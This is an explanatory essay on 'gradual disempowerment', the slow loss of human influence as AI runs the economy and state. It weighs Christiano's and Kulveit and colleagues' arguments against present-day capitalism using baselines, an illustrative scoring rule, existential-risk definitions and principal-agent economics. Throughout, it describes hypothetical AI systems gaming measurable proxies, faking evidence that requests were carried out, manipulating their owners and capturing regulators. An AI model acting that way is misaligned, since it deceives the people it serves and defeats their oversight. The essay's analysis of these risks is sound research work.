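# Would a gradual loss of human influence over the economy be worse than today's society?

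## A future in which people own the economy but do not steer it

Gradual disempowerment is a step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture, with no single seizure of power. The idea comes from research on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), where the better-known scenarios involve an AI system suddenly taking over. In gradual disempowerment, companies, ministries and households hand more and more tasks to AI systems because the systems do the work better or more cheaply, and after some decades people decide very little. Property law may not change, and people still hold the shares, the bank accounts and the votes.

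Researchers disagree about how bad this would be. People in this scenario could be much richer than anyone alive today, and nobody might ever threaten them, but they could no longer change the course of their society. Under present-day capitalism, managers already ignore some shareholders and governments ignore some voters, so how bad the scenario seems depends a good deal on what one compares it with.

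### One household

In a hypothetical family several decades from now, neither parent has a job, because AI systems and robots do everything an employer might once have paid them to do. The couple and their two children live on dividends from shares in a few hundred companies. AI systems run those companies at every level, and the companies do well. The family has a bigger house than the grandparents had, medicine that nobody could buy in 2026, and an account balance that doubles every few years.

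The parents also tell their investment fund to avoid firms that cheat customers. The fund invests in firms with excellent ethics ratings, but those firms earned their ratings because their software learned, over millions of trials, what the raters look at. The parents pay a charity to restore a wetland on another continent and get monthly photographs of herons, but the charity's software picks whichever pictures keep donors giving. They ask for safer streets, and recorded crime falls because filing a complaint now takes a whole afternoon. They vote for a party that promises to look into all this, and it wins and passes a law that addresses the problem in name only.

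Nobody robs the family or openly refuses its requests. Each time it asks for something, it receives convincing evidence that the request was carried out. The parents could hire an adviser to find out what really happened, but the adviser would be another AI system whose work they cannot judge. Economists call what a client loses through this kind of problem an agency cost.

### How measurable goals crowd out the rest

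The family's disappointments follow examples in Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019). Christiano, who researches AI alignment (how to make AI systems do what people intend), thought the usual picture of a malicious machine that surprises its creators was probably wrong. The first part of his essay describes a slower failure. He supposes that engineers can build systems that score well on whatever the engineers measure, but have not solved "intent alignment", the problem of reliably building systems that try to do what their users want.

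Christiano begins by distinguishing goals that are easy to measure from goals that are not. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep whatever works, or it can build a model of his behaviour and search for the action that wins his vote. Helping Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice is harder. The helper gets no quick result showing whether the help was any good, so trial and error alone is not enough, and the helper has to understand why a piece of advice would lead to the kind of society Bob wants. Christiano also contrasts reducing reported crime with preventing crime, and raising the life satisfaction that people report with helping them live well. The contrast that matters most for the household is between wealth on paper and effective control over resources.

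People already find measurable goals easier to pursue than goals that are hard to measure. Christiano argues that machine learning widens this gap because it can try an enormous number of strategies and keep those that score best.

A proxy is a measurable stand-in for something people care about, as reported crime is for actual crime. It works well enough as long as the easiest way to improve the measure is to improve what it stands for. If a police chief has a dozen ideas for lowering reported crime, patrols will probably be among the better ones. A system that searches through millions of ideas will also find ways to discourage victims from reporting crimes, and some of these will be easier than patrols.

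Christiano describes this separation in four institutions. Companies deliver value to customers as measured by profit, but eventually the profit comes mostly from manipulating customers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft. Police forces create a false sense of security by hiding their failures and suppressing complaints. Lawmaking drifts towards whatever seems to address a problem, and the easiest way to create that impression is to weaken people's ability to perceive the problem. Investors "own" (his quotation marks) shares in ever more profitable companies, but when they try to use the profits to affect the world, their advisers manipulate them into thinking that they have.

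For a while, people can improve a proxy when they notice it has gone bad, or add a rule against the worst abuses. But these repairs grow more complicated along with everything else, until people can no longer work them out by unaided reasoning. They then hand the repairs over to trial and error too, guided by another easily measured target. Eventually, on Christiano's account, any large attempt at reform is opposed by the combined efforts of millions of systems pursuing simple goals.

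He does not expect a clear moment of alarm. Many people vaguely sense that something is wrong, and populist movements demand reform without knowing quite what to reform. A state that slows the process falls behind its rivals economically and militarily. The usual signs of decline would not be much help either, because the system has learned to produce the appearance of prosperity.

Christiano concedes that educated observers would face "genuine ambiguity and uncertainty" over whether things were going well or badly. For a while, people would be growing richer. In the short term, the loss of control would look much like corporate lobbying against the public interest, or like the familiar trouble institutions have with their own staff. He also allows that people could reasonably argue over whether the purposes AI systems end up serving are so much worse than those of public companies' shareholders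 or corrupt officials.

However, the concession covers only "a while" and "the short term". In the essay's longer view, people lose any real ability to influence where their society goes, and by the time civilisation spreads to other stars, present human values are one weak force among many. The essay's second part adds a possible later and violent breakdown, in which people lose control altogether. Christiano offers a mechanism and a story, but no data and no model of how fast any of it would happen. He says that none of the concerns was new, and a sympathetic reviewer later granted that the essay was light on concrete details.

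### Why institutions have served people so far

Christiano's story depends on AI systems that pursue the wrong targets. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, the paper that gave the subject its name, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argued that people could lose their influence even if each system did exactly what its operator asked. In their view, economies and states satisfy human wants partly because people control them explicitly, by voting, boycotting companies or going on strike. The more important reason, they think, is that these institutions have never been able to run without people.

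Kulveit and colleagues give the example of a cup of coffee. Anyone in a rich city can buy one, thanks to farmers, shippers, agricultural scientists and baristas who mostly work out of self-interest and don't know the customer. This works for customers because they have money, which they get mainly by doing paid work themselves. The paper puts US consumer spending at about 70% of national output, and labour's share of output at about 60%, where it has been for over a century. If AI does the work instead, money by default stops flowing to workers, and businesses have less reason to produce what workers would like to buy. The paper argues that earlier machines did not have this effect because they took over narrow tasks and left people to do the rest, as when a calculator does the arithmetic but someone still has to know which sum to do.

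The same reasoning applies to governments. States have needed their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gave rulers a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs guards, who can refuse orders. "Rentier states", which are funded by oil or similar revenue, come closest to being an exception. Their governments tax people little, can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army, and have less reason to listen to anyone else. A state funded by taxes on AI companies and policed by machines would be in a similar position, but would need even fewer human staff.

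Competition pushes firms and governments to replace people with AI. A firm that insists on human managers loses business to one that does not, and a country that insists on human officials and soldiers fears falling behind its neighbours. People also cannot easily use one institution to correct another. If the state taxes the AI companies and pays every citizen an income, the citizens are no longer poor, but they now depend on a government that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden.

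*Gradual Disempowerment* claims only that today's institutions are "fairly aligned" with what people want, and takes no position on whether they are just. It also notes that the importance of human labour as a safeguard is hard to recognise because nobody has ever seen a society without it. For the same reason, nobody can measure that importance directly. Laws, habits and officials' convictions also keep institutions in line, and these might outlast the need for workers. Against this, *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that decision-makers who resist the pressure to replace people will eventually lose their place to those who give in. That is plausible for companies in a competitive market, but less obviously true of a rich state with no serious rival, or of a group of states that agree on common rules.

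### Losing influence and losing the means to live

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of the outcome. In **relative disempowerment**, people lose influence while society, and often they themselves, grow richer. Labour's share of national income falls towards zero, but people live on capital, government transfers or a universal basic income. Output grows fast and the usual statistics look excellent, but a growing share of the activity they measure has nothing to do with human wants. In the extreme case, almost all of it goes into vast computing facilities and calculations that no person understands or has any use for.

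In **absolute disempowerment**, people lose so much influence that they struggle to meet basic needs, even though the economy is enormous. The paper describes several ways this could happen. AI-run firms might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, making food and housing unaffordable even as total output rises. Markets might also stop maintaining the supply chains that only humans need, so that some goods become expensive and later some necessities become impossible to find. Other things could stay cheap, such as virtual worlds full of AI characters and drugs that induce pleasant states of mind. The paper compares people in this condition to cattle on an industrial farm, which neither understand nor influence the systems they live in.

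The paper treats a permanent loss of human influence as an existential catastrophe, an event that destroys most of humanity's long-term potential, whether or not anyone dies. It says that in the relative form, the loss of potential would be enormous even if quality of life never fell below its present level, because people could no longer direct the world's resources to their own ends. Someone who cares mainly about how well people live from day to day could agree that people would lose this ability but reject the conclusion that the loss would be enormous.

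### Three versions of the same future

The two degrees do not fully determine what living in such a world would be like, since a rich person without influence may or may not know they lack it. It helps to distinguish three versions.

*Rich but frustrated.* The parents suspect that the herons are not theirs. They have compared notes with other donors and changed funds twice, and they know that little of what they ask for happens. Their income is still far above anything their grandparents had, but they know they can't use it for anything beyond their own comfort.

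*Contented but deceived.* In this case the photographs fool the parents, who believe they have restored a wetland, cleaned up several industries and voted in a good government, and are pleased with their lives. This case is closest to that of Christiano's investors. The cheap virtual worlds and drugs that Kulveit and colleagues mention could produce the same contentment with less effort, although people may then have stopped asking about the wetland rather than come to believe something false about it.

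The family could also end up poor, either because its dividends stop covering the food bill or because it loses its shares. This is absolute disempowerment, and few people would call it better than life in a rich country today. People disagree about how likely it is and how soon it might follow one of the other two outcomes.

A society could contain all three at once or pass from one to another. A family might be content for thirty years, frustrated for ten and then poor.

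### The idea and the economy in late 2026

The technology press covered the argument soon after the paper came out, including in The Decoder's *Study warns*. It reached a general audience in October 2026 with CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop* (2026). CBS illustrated the idea with an imaginary manufacturer, Hammer Co., whose chief executive likes the staff and knows their families. A rival buys robots that make hammers faster and cheaper, customers want cheap hammers, and so the chief executive fires everybody. The example is mostly about jobs, but the chief executive also keeps the company without being able to run it as he or she would like. Kulveit told CBS News that states which do not need their citizens are less likely to be democratic. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, said that people lose skills they no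 longer practise and so cannot step in when the machine gets a task wrong.

Firms in 2026 are a long way from Hammer Co. Many buy AI, but very few let it run anything by itself. More than half of US businesses paid for an AI product or service as of September, according to FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). The rate is much lower in the Census Bureau's survey, which asks firms whether they use AI. It was about 18% in April, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), and roughly one business in ten replied. Most of the firms that used AI did so in three business functions or fewer, and two thirds used it only to help people with tasks. The paper also reports that 2% of firms cut jobs because of AI. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States,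 Britain, Germany and Australia. Some 69% of their firms used AI, but nine in ten executives saw no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The most direct evidence on who takes the decisions is a European Union survey of small and medium-sized firms, summarised in dpa-AFX's *EU Survey Highlights Growing Use Of AI In European Companies* (2026). Some 42% used AI or software that helps to manage staff; most said that people took the decisions, and only 2% described them as fully automated.

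## Worse than what: the standards of comparison

A visitor from 2026 might envy the family with the heron photographs, while someone who knew what the same machines could have done if they had followed the family's wishes might pity it. The two observers could agree on every fact about the family's life and still judge it differently, because they are comparing it with different things.

A baseline is the situation people compare a future with when they call it better or worse. Three baselines come up in arguments about gradual disempowerment.

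*Today* means the world of 2026, with its incomes, elections, frauds and diseases. Most people probably have this comparison in mind when they ask whether a future would be worse than capitalism.

*Today's path* is what would happen over the same decades if AI never became much stronger than it is now. Economies would keep growing at about their usual pace, and governments would improve or decay for the usual reasons. This is the right baseline for deciding whether to halt AI development, because the rest of society would keep changing after 2026 even if AI did not.

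*The best attainable future* is one in which AI becomes as powerful as it does in the gradual-loss scenario, but people successfully direct it towards what they want. This baseline suits someone who assumes powerful AI will be built and is choosing between careful and careless ways of building it.

People in the debate often switch between these baselines without saying so. Kulveit and colleagues do it in a single sentence, where they call relative disempowerment an "enormous loss of human potential" even if life gets no worse than it is now. They compare quality of life with today's, and potential with what humanity could achieve in the best attainable future. Both claims can be true, but a reader who is still comparing with today will find "enormous loss" exaggerated.

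Commenters on *What failure looks like* also used different baselines. Wei Dai, who has written a good deal on AI risk, used the best attainable future. He considered a future in which AI systems expect to control most of the universe and so see no need to take what people still own. He thought this "almost as bad" as a violent breakdown from the viewpoint of "astronomical waste", meaning the loss of all the good that a civilisation could do with the resources of other stars. Tobias Baumann used today's world as his baseline, asking why the problems Christiano described should be worse than those of contemporary societies.

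### A rule of thumb

A little arithmetic shows how much depends on the baseline. The formula here is an illustration devised for this comparison. It does not come from the research literature, and its inputs are guesses:

score = Y × s × e

Y is the size of the economy as a multiple of today's. The human share, s, is the fraction of output to which people hold a legal claim. Effectiveness, e, is the fraction of those claims that gets people what they would want if they were well informed. The deceived family's donation therefore adds nothing to e. The family is delighted with its wetland, but the parents would not want to pay for photographs alone if they knew that was all they were getting.

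| | Y | s | e | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Today's path, after 50 years | 2.7 | 1 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Gradual disempowerment | 50 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 1.0 |
| Best attainable future | 50 | 1 | 0.6 | 30 |

The 0.6 for today means that people get what they want from six dollars in every ten and lose the rest to fraud, waste, bad advice and things they regret buying. This is an assumption, because nobody has measured the share. The row for today's path is based on assumed growth of 2% a year and an unchanged population.

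In the disempowerment row, people hold claims to half of an economy fifty times the size of today's, so on paper they are 25 times as rich. But only 4% of those claims get them what they want, which gives a score of 1.0. That is two thirds higher than today's score but about 97% lower than the 30 they could have had. It is also lower than the 1.6 on today's path, which would pass 1.0 after about 26 years of ordinary growth.

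People do as well as today when 50 × 0.5 × e = 0.6, which gives e = 0.024. Above that figure they do better than today, and below it they do worse. At e = 0.02, the score is 0.5. So the answer changes somewhere between four cents in the dollar and two, a difference nobody could forecast. To match today's path after fifty years, e would have to be about 0.065.

If we replace the guess about today's effectiveness with any other value, e₀, the disempowered future scores higher than today whenever e / e₀ is greater than 1 / (Y × s), which here is 1/25. By this measure, people are better off as long as their claims remain more than 4% as effective as they are now.

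Faster growth makes the disempowered future look better in only some of the comparisons. If the AI economy were 500 times the size of today's, the disempowered future would score 10, far above both today and today's path. But the best attainable future would also be ten times larger, at 300, so the loss relative to it would still be 97%. This may be why people who expect enormous growth and people who fear a loss of control argue for so long without persuading each other.

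The score of 30 is open to dispute. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, suggested in the same thread that people could use AI to improve their own reasoning. Well-directed AI might then raise effectiveness above its present level, and an e of 0.9 would give a score of 45. But a world that took the time to direct its AI well might grow more slowly. If its economy were only 20 times today's size, the score would be 12, and the disempowered future would fall short of it by 92% instead of 97%.

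How far e would fall depends on how well owners can check their agents' work, and s depends on whether people keep their property.

### Where the rule fails

An e of 0.04 is an average, so it can describe quite different lives. Everything the family buys might be nearly worthless, or one fifteenth of its income might work as well as money does today while the rest achieves nothing. In the second case, because the family is 25 times as rich, that fifteenth would still buy it more food, housing and medicine than a family gets now, and only its larger wishes would go unmet. This is the "rich but frustrated" household, and the rule gives it the same score as a household whose medicine doesn't work.

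Effectiveness can also be negative. Some products, such as gambling for an addict, leave their buyers worse off than if they had kept their money. Suppose that 95% of people's spending has an effectiveness of 0.04, and that each dollar of the other 5% does a dollar's worth of harm. Average effectiveness is then 0.038 − 0.05 = −0.012, and the score is −0.3. If the economy doubles in size, the score falls to −0.6. Growth makes people worse off in this case, so a defence of the scenario that relies on growth would fail.

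The rule also ignores distribution. A score of 1.0 could mean that everybody has 1.0, or that one person in ten has 10 and the others have nothing, which would leave most people in absolute disempowerment. Even without such extremes, an extra dollar usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one, but the rule counts both dollars equally.

The rule's most serious omission is freedom. If a system looked after people so well that e rose to 0.9, but on condition that nobody was ever allowed to change the arrangement, it would score 45 with Y at 50 and s at 1. That is more than the best attainable future in the table. Yet many people would reasonably refuse to live under it because they also want a say, and the rule measures only how much they get of what they want from the economy.

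### A catastrophe in which everyone is better off

Kulveit and colleagues call this loss an "existential catastrophe", a phrase that has always covered more than the mass death it suggests. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either annihilate the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He called sudden extinctions "bangs". In his "whimpers", an advanced civilisation gradually and irrevocably changes until the things we value have disappeared or exist only to "a minuscule degree" of what it could have achieved. Christiano borrowed from the same T. S. Eliot line when he described his slow failure scenario as going out with a whimper.

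Bostrom's definition refers to potential, so a future can meet it without anyone being worse off than people are now. Even a minuscule degree of an enormous potential may be more than exists today. The disempowered future in the table achieves a thirtieth of what was possible, which is more than today's total.

Bostrom also saw that the answer depends on whose good is being considered, a problem he left unsolved. If "desirable" means desirable for people now alive, many of whom would like to live long enough to benefit from future technology, even a smooth transition to a splendid civilisation eighty years from now would count as a catastrophe, because almost all of them would have died before it arrived.

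Later definitions keep the reference to potential. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) quotes a 2013 version of Bostrom's definition, which refers to humanity's "potential for desirable future development", and a shorter one by the philosopher Toby Ord, "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". She regards the two as essentially equivalent but finds "potential" hard to define. Ord considers equating it with the best future that is still possible. Greaves objects that, on this reading, humanity would lose no potential under a worldwide dictatorship that had a 1% chance of being overthrown, because the best future would still be possible. Yet the dictatorship's arrival looks like exactly the kind of event that "existential catastrophe" should cover.

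She prefers a definition in terms of expected value, which is the average of the possible futures' values, each weighted by its probability. Write E for the expected value of the future as things stand, E_C for its expected value if the event C happened, and E_X for its expected value if humanity went extinct at once and without pain. C is an existential catastrophe if

E − E_C > α × (E − E_X)

where α is some large fraction. The bracket on the right is everything that extinction would cost, and the event qualifies if it would cost more than the fraction α of that. Greaves says that α might be 90%, though 50% would also be reasonable.

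The scores in the table illustrate this if one treats them as the values of whole futures, with extinction at zero. Suppose that people in 2026 have an even chance of the best attainable future and of today's path. The expected value is then 15.8. Permanent disempowerment would reduce it to 1.0, a loss of 94%, which counts as an existential catastrophe under both the 50% and the 90% thresholds. If the chance of the best attainable future is only 10%, the expected value is 4.4 and the loss is 77%, which meets only the 50% threshold. If the chance is 1%, the loss is 47%, which meets neither. The three cases differ only in how good people's prospects were before disempowerment, since people end up with the same lives in each, and those lives are better than today's by the same amount.

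A fourth baseline is humanity's present prospects, which lie between today's path and the best attainable future. Greaves describes existential catastrophes as "enormously worse than the status quo". In her framework, the status quo is the expected value of the future as it now stands, but a reader could easily take the phrase to mean present living conditions.

Another of Greaves's examples fits the contented but deceived family. A dictatorship takes over the world and secretly makes its rule permanent, while its subjects still rationally hope to overthrow it. Greaves thinks it most natural to say that the catastrophe happened at the takeover, even though only the regime's inner circle knows its rule is permanent, and that discovering the truth would not be a further catastrophe. This is why she asks what C would bring about, not merely what it would be evidence for. By the same reasoning,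 people could go through an existential catastrophe while believing that things were going well.

Unlike a takeover, however, gradual disempowerment does not happen on a particular date. One of Greaves's alternative definitions handles this better. It uses the objective chances of good and bad futures to calculate expected value at two different times, and the test is whether that value has dropped by a large fraction in between. A forty-year decline can meet this test as easily as a coup. Greaves is inclined to reject the definition because it is unclear which scientific description of the world should supply the chances, but it may be worth using despite that problem when a process has no decisive moment.

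Bostrom's definition requires the loss to be permanent, and Ord intends his to be read the same way. Greaves's formula has no such condition, so a short burst of suffering on a vast enough scale could satisfy it even if life then went back to normal. She notes that one might add permanence, because in the cases that worry people in practice the loss lasts for the rest of humanity's future. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of several routes to catastrophe, counts people as permanently disempowered only if they lose both meaningful influence and every realistic means of getting it back. It allows that they might remain numerous and prosperous throughout, and adds that deciding which forms of influence matter is partly a value judgement. Whether the comfort of the people then living could outweigh the loss depends largely on how much weight one gives to the far larger number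 who might live later.

### Whose today?

The family in the scenario lives like a prosperous household in a rich country, as do most of the people who argue about the scenario, but very many people in 2026 are far poorer. According to the World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026), 811 million people, about one in ten, live on less than $3 a day, and 3.7 billion, nearly half of humanity, live on less than $8.30. The UN Statistics Division's *No poverty*, which also uses the $3 line, puts the number in extreme poverty slightly higher, at 826 million. The $3 line takes account of differences in prices between countries.

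People below the extreme poverty line tend to go without basic needs such as food and shelter (Mahler 2026, *Extreme Poverty*). This is very close to what Kulveit and colleagues call absolute disempowerment. A tenth of humanity already lives in that condition, at least materially, for reasons that have little to do with AI.

By the rule of thumb, a person with $3 a day would have $75 if everyone's claims grew in proportion. At one fifteenth of today's effectiveness, that would be worth $5 a day in present terms, an improvement that still leaves the person poor. The true gain might be larger, because very poor people spend most of their money on food and shelter, where even agents who are good at faking results would find it harder to deceive them. Anyone can tell whether a sack of rice has arrived, but the state of a wetland is harder to check.

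However, proportional growth is an optimistic assumption. Most poor people live by their work and own very little, so if workers were no longer needed and income went only to owners, the poor would get nothing unless a government or someone else shared the proceeds. The change from today could therefore be better for the world's poor than for anyone else, or worse.

Today's path is not the same for everyone either. The World Bank counts about 2.3 billion people in extreme poverty in 1990, and the number has since fallen by nearly two thirds, mainly because of growth in East and South Asia. But the poverty rate has not changed since 2019, and without stronger growth per person the Bank expects more extremely poor people in 2030 than there are now. Steady growth of 2% a year may be a fair guess for the average household, but it is optimistic for the poorest. Older poverty figures should be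 compared with newer ones carefully, because the Bank raised its poverty line from $2.15 to $3 a day in June 2025. Our World in Data's *$3 a day* (2025) points out that this added 125 million people to the count without anyone becoming poorer.

### Whether it is already happening

In a comment on *What failure looks like*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read blog on AI, asked whether the essay was about the future or "just a description of current events". He thought that since well before machine learning, institutions had been losing the ability to pursue anything that short-term feedback can't measure, and that machine learning had then made the problem much worse. A later commenter, niplav, suspected something similar about how internet companies capture people's attention, but admitted having done no research on it.

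This objection might be about how little influence people have now, or about whether that influence is growing or shrinking. If people already have very little, the scenario looks better by comparison. Suppose today's effectiveness is 0.04 rather than 0.6. Today's score is then 0.04, and a future with the same effectiveness and 25 times the claims scores 25 times as much. Someone who believes that ordinary people have almost no influence under present-day capitalism therefore lacks one of the main reasons to think gradual disempowerment would be worse.

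If the complaint is about direction, it changes the forecast for today's path. If effectiveness falls by 1% a year while the economy grows by 2%, today's path scores about 1.0 after fifty years, the same as the disempowered future, instead of 1.6. On those numbers, people would end up in about the same position with or without powerful AI.

It is hard to tell whether effectiveness is falling. Anyone who thinks it is should show the decline with some measure, but no satisfactory one seems to exist. Incomes and life expectancy have mostly risen over the long run. Companies may well have become better at achieving their aims, but Christiano would expect that too, since he worries that their aims drift away from what customers and owners want. Others feel that people around them have become less hopeful and less able to shape their lives. They may be right, or bad news may have distorted their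 impression. The lack of a measure doesn't refute them, because the argument is about things that are hard to measure, but it leaves them with little to persuade anyone else.

Baumann's version of the objection was more cautious than Mowshowitz's. He wrote that people and companies have always chased what is easy to measure and sought influence, and that societies usually keep this in check to some degree. He saw no strong reason to expect advanced AI to make it worse, since a system with general intelligence should also be able to pursue goals that are hard to measure. Christiano replied that machine learning at the time mostly meant trying many things and doing more of what worked. He agreed that AI did not have to work this way and said he was describing what he thought was most likely to go wrong. This concession makes the comparison with today depend on how engineers continue to build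 these systems.

Donald Hobson doubted that AI systems that learn by trial and error, and are only a little better than those of 2019, would be "significantly more powerful or less aligned than modern capitalism". A system built to reduce reported crime might begin by making the forms for reporting it longer, but people would notice and correct it. It would have to fail this way many times before it found a trick that nobody could spot, and each public outcry would slow the adoption of similar systems. The argument is persuasive for the systems he had in mind, which never act outside a fixed set of options, but much weaker for systems that can foresee which tricks people will notice.

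Kulveit and colleagues reply differently. They accept that human institutions have done terrible things, including genocide, and that markets still sustain human trafficking. But they argue that those institutions all depended on human labour, which gave people some influence over them, and that institutions that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. This gave little protection to the victims, many of whom died long before any collapse, but it limited how far an economy or a state could drift from what people need. That limit would disappear if machines did all the work. On this account, today's society may have many of the scenario's problems but not their cause, because it still depends on human labour.

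*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, draws a similar distinction. It examines "situational disempowerment", which can happen to a person while using an AI system, and describes the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues as a more permanent, structural and pervasive form. It also suggests how the first could lead to the second. Teams of people and AI systems might produce work that reflects human values less well than the work of purely human teams, but still win the business because they are more efficient. Ordinary competition would then spread disempowerment from individual users through the economy. In the 2026 business surveys, most firms that use AI use it only to help people with their tasks, which suggests that this has not gone very far.

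## What economic theory says about owners who cannot judge their agents

In economic terms, the parents who paid for a wetland are the principal, who wants something done, and the charity is the agent, which does it for them. A principal-agent problem arises when the agent has aims of its own and the principal cannot see everything the agent knows or does. Economists have long studied this problem, and AI researchers have begun to use their work. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026), for instance, applies the framework to AI agents that work for people and for each other.

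This work is relevant to effectiveness, the e in the rule of thumb. No economic model predicts how far effectiveness would fall, but several explain what makes an agent more or less costly to the principal.

### The founder's new office

In 1932, the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means described how ownership of America's largest companies had spread among so many shareholders that the managers, who owned little, were in charge. Berle and Means looked mainly to the law for a remedy. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, were more interested in what investors and managers would do about the problem on their own. They took their epigraph from Adam Smith, who thought in 1776 that some "negligence and profusion" must always prevail in such companies.

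Suppose a founder owns her whole company and is tempted to spend $100,000 of its money on a grander office. She would bear the full cost herself. Once she has sold 80% of the shares, the office costs her only $20,000 because the new shareholders pay the rest, so she will buy things she would once have thought too expensive.

Agency cost is what the owners lose through problems like this. The lecture notes *Back to Jensen and Meckling* divide it into monitoring costs (such as an audit), bonding costs (what the manager spends to prove her good faith) and residual loss (the value lost despite both). When a founder who manages her own company sells shares in it, buyers can guess that she will want a grander office, so they offer less for the shares. She therefore bears much of the cost herself and has a reason to invite auditors in. According to *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen* (2025), conflicts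 of interest impose costs on every organisation, and different activities end up in different kinds of organisation partly because some kinds keep those costs lower.

The founder has this reason only because the buyers know roughly how founders misbehave. It never occurred to the parents that the charity might send somebody else's herons, so they did not ask for a discount.

Shareholders' losses to managers today are hard to measure. Audit fees and executive pay appear in the accounts, but nobody can observe the residual loss, which is the gap between what a company earned and what it would have earned under perfectly faithful managers. If managers waste one percentage point of a 5% return each year, $100,000 grows to about $324,000 over thirty years instead of $432,000, which is a quarter less but still more than three times the original sum. In practice, outside investors have mostly got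 their money back, often with a good profit, and people go on buying shares in companies they could never run.

### Paying for the part one can measure

A return on shares is easy to measure. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an agent who has several tasks, only some of which the principal can measure. One of its examples is the American dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect what the tests left out, such as curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

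In the model, the agent decides how much effort to put into each task. The effort brings the principal a benefit B and costs the agent C. The principal sees only an imperfect measure of the effort, and pays a fixed wage plus a bonus that rises with the measure at a rate α. With a single measure, the joint gain of the two parties is

B − C − ½ r α² σ²

where r is the agent's dislike of risk and σ² is the variance of the error in the measure. The last term is the cost of making somebody's pay depend partly on luck. The fixed wage drops out because it only moves money from one party to the other. The agent cares about pay and effort but not about B, so if all work is equally tiring, a bonus for one task draws effort away from the others.

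An example with invented numbers shows how much damage this can do. A teacher on a fixed salary is content to work 40 hours a week and, as the school asks, splits them equally between tested and untested skills. Suppose the value of teaching each kind of skill is ten times the square root of the hours spent on it, so that the first hours do the most good. Each kind of teaching is then worth about 45, and the whole week 89. The school now offers a large bonus for test scores, and the teacher works 48 hours, all of them on tested skills. The measured result rises by 55%, from 45 to 69. But the whole week is now also worth only 69, over a fifth less than before, even though the teacher works eight more hours.

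The bonus would help if the untested skills were worth less than about 45% as much as the tested ones. The benefit of the additional hours would then outweigh the harm from neglecting the untested skills, even compared with a salaried teacher who divided the week in the best possible way.

Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when good measures exist and workers respond strongly to bonuses. The harder one task is to measure, the weaker the incentives should be for any other task that competes for the same time. They thought this might explain why so many employees have fixed salaries, and why a newspaper may pay freelance writers by the word but staff reporters a salary. They also mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave her geography pupils the answers to a state test to improve her rating.

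The paper also suggests two remedies. An employer can give the measurable tasks to one worker, who earns a bonus for them, and the hard-to-measure tasks to another, who earns a fixed salary. The employer can also use rules instead of rewards. For example, an official whose work is hard to judge should have less freedom to do private business in office hours than a salesperson on commission, who already has a financial reason to focus on the job.

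A fixed salary works in the model only because the teacher will do a fair amount of good teaching without a bonus. Machine learning as Christiano described it is closer to a pure bonus scheme. An intent-aligned system would be the equivalent of the salaried teacher, but the engineers in his story have not built one.

### What happens to the things a target leaves out

The teacher in the example stops at 48 hours. An AI system could push much further towards its target, and the effect on everything else could be much larger.

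Economists have long known that contracts leave things out. For example, a contract for a crop of peas may not settle who pays if the peas are rotten. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) describes contracts between people as usually, and perhaps necessarily, incomplete, and treats the goals people give AI systems as similarly incomplete. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this idea mathematically.

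In this model, a person cares about L attributes of the world but can tell a robot about only J of them, where J < L. The person's utility, U, rises with every attribute. The attributes compete for resources, so the robot cannot raise them all without limit. The model represents this limit with a function C, which also rises with every attribute and must stay at or below zero. Each attribute also has a lowest possible value. The robot gets a proxy for U that depends only on the attributes the person mentioned, and it keeps increasing this proxy until it can go no higher.

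The paper's example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. U is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement quality into the proxy because the other two are harder to measure. In the table below, the starting values and the floor of zero for each attribute are illustrative, and the rest follows from the paper's formulas.

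| | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 6.8 | 4 | 17.6 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Back to the starting utility | 6.8 | 2 | 13.6 | 17.6 |
| Highest proxy | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the system does what its designers hoped, and utility rises from 17.6 to 20. Utility then falls while the proxy keeps improving. Near the end, the system gives up a lot of diversity and well-being for a tiny gain in the proxy. As the proxy rises by the last 4%, from 13.6 to 14.1, utility falls from 17.6 to 14.1.

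In general, if the process settles down, every attribute omitted from the robot's score ends at its lowest possible value, because if it were any higher, the robot could still lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise its score. This need not leave people worse off than before, since the lowest value might be tolerable.

The main theorem identifies when optimising an incomplete proxy must eventually drive utility down to any given level u, however low. The condition is that, for every u, the set of states of the world that are feasible (C ≤ 0) and at least as good as u (U ≥ u) is compact, which roughly means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Then, for any u, any incomplete proxy and any attribute it omits, there is some value B such that, if the attribute can fall below B, optimising the proxy eventually brings utility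 down to u or lower. If the set is not compact for some u, at least one incomplete proxy does not force utility down in this way.

Diminishing returns are the main reason the condition would hold. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility added by a little more of it, relative to the resources used. The theorem applies if each attribute's sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows and some technical conditions hold.

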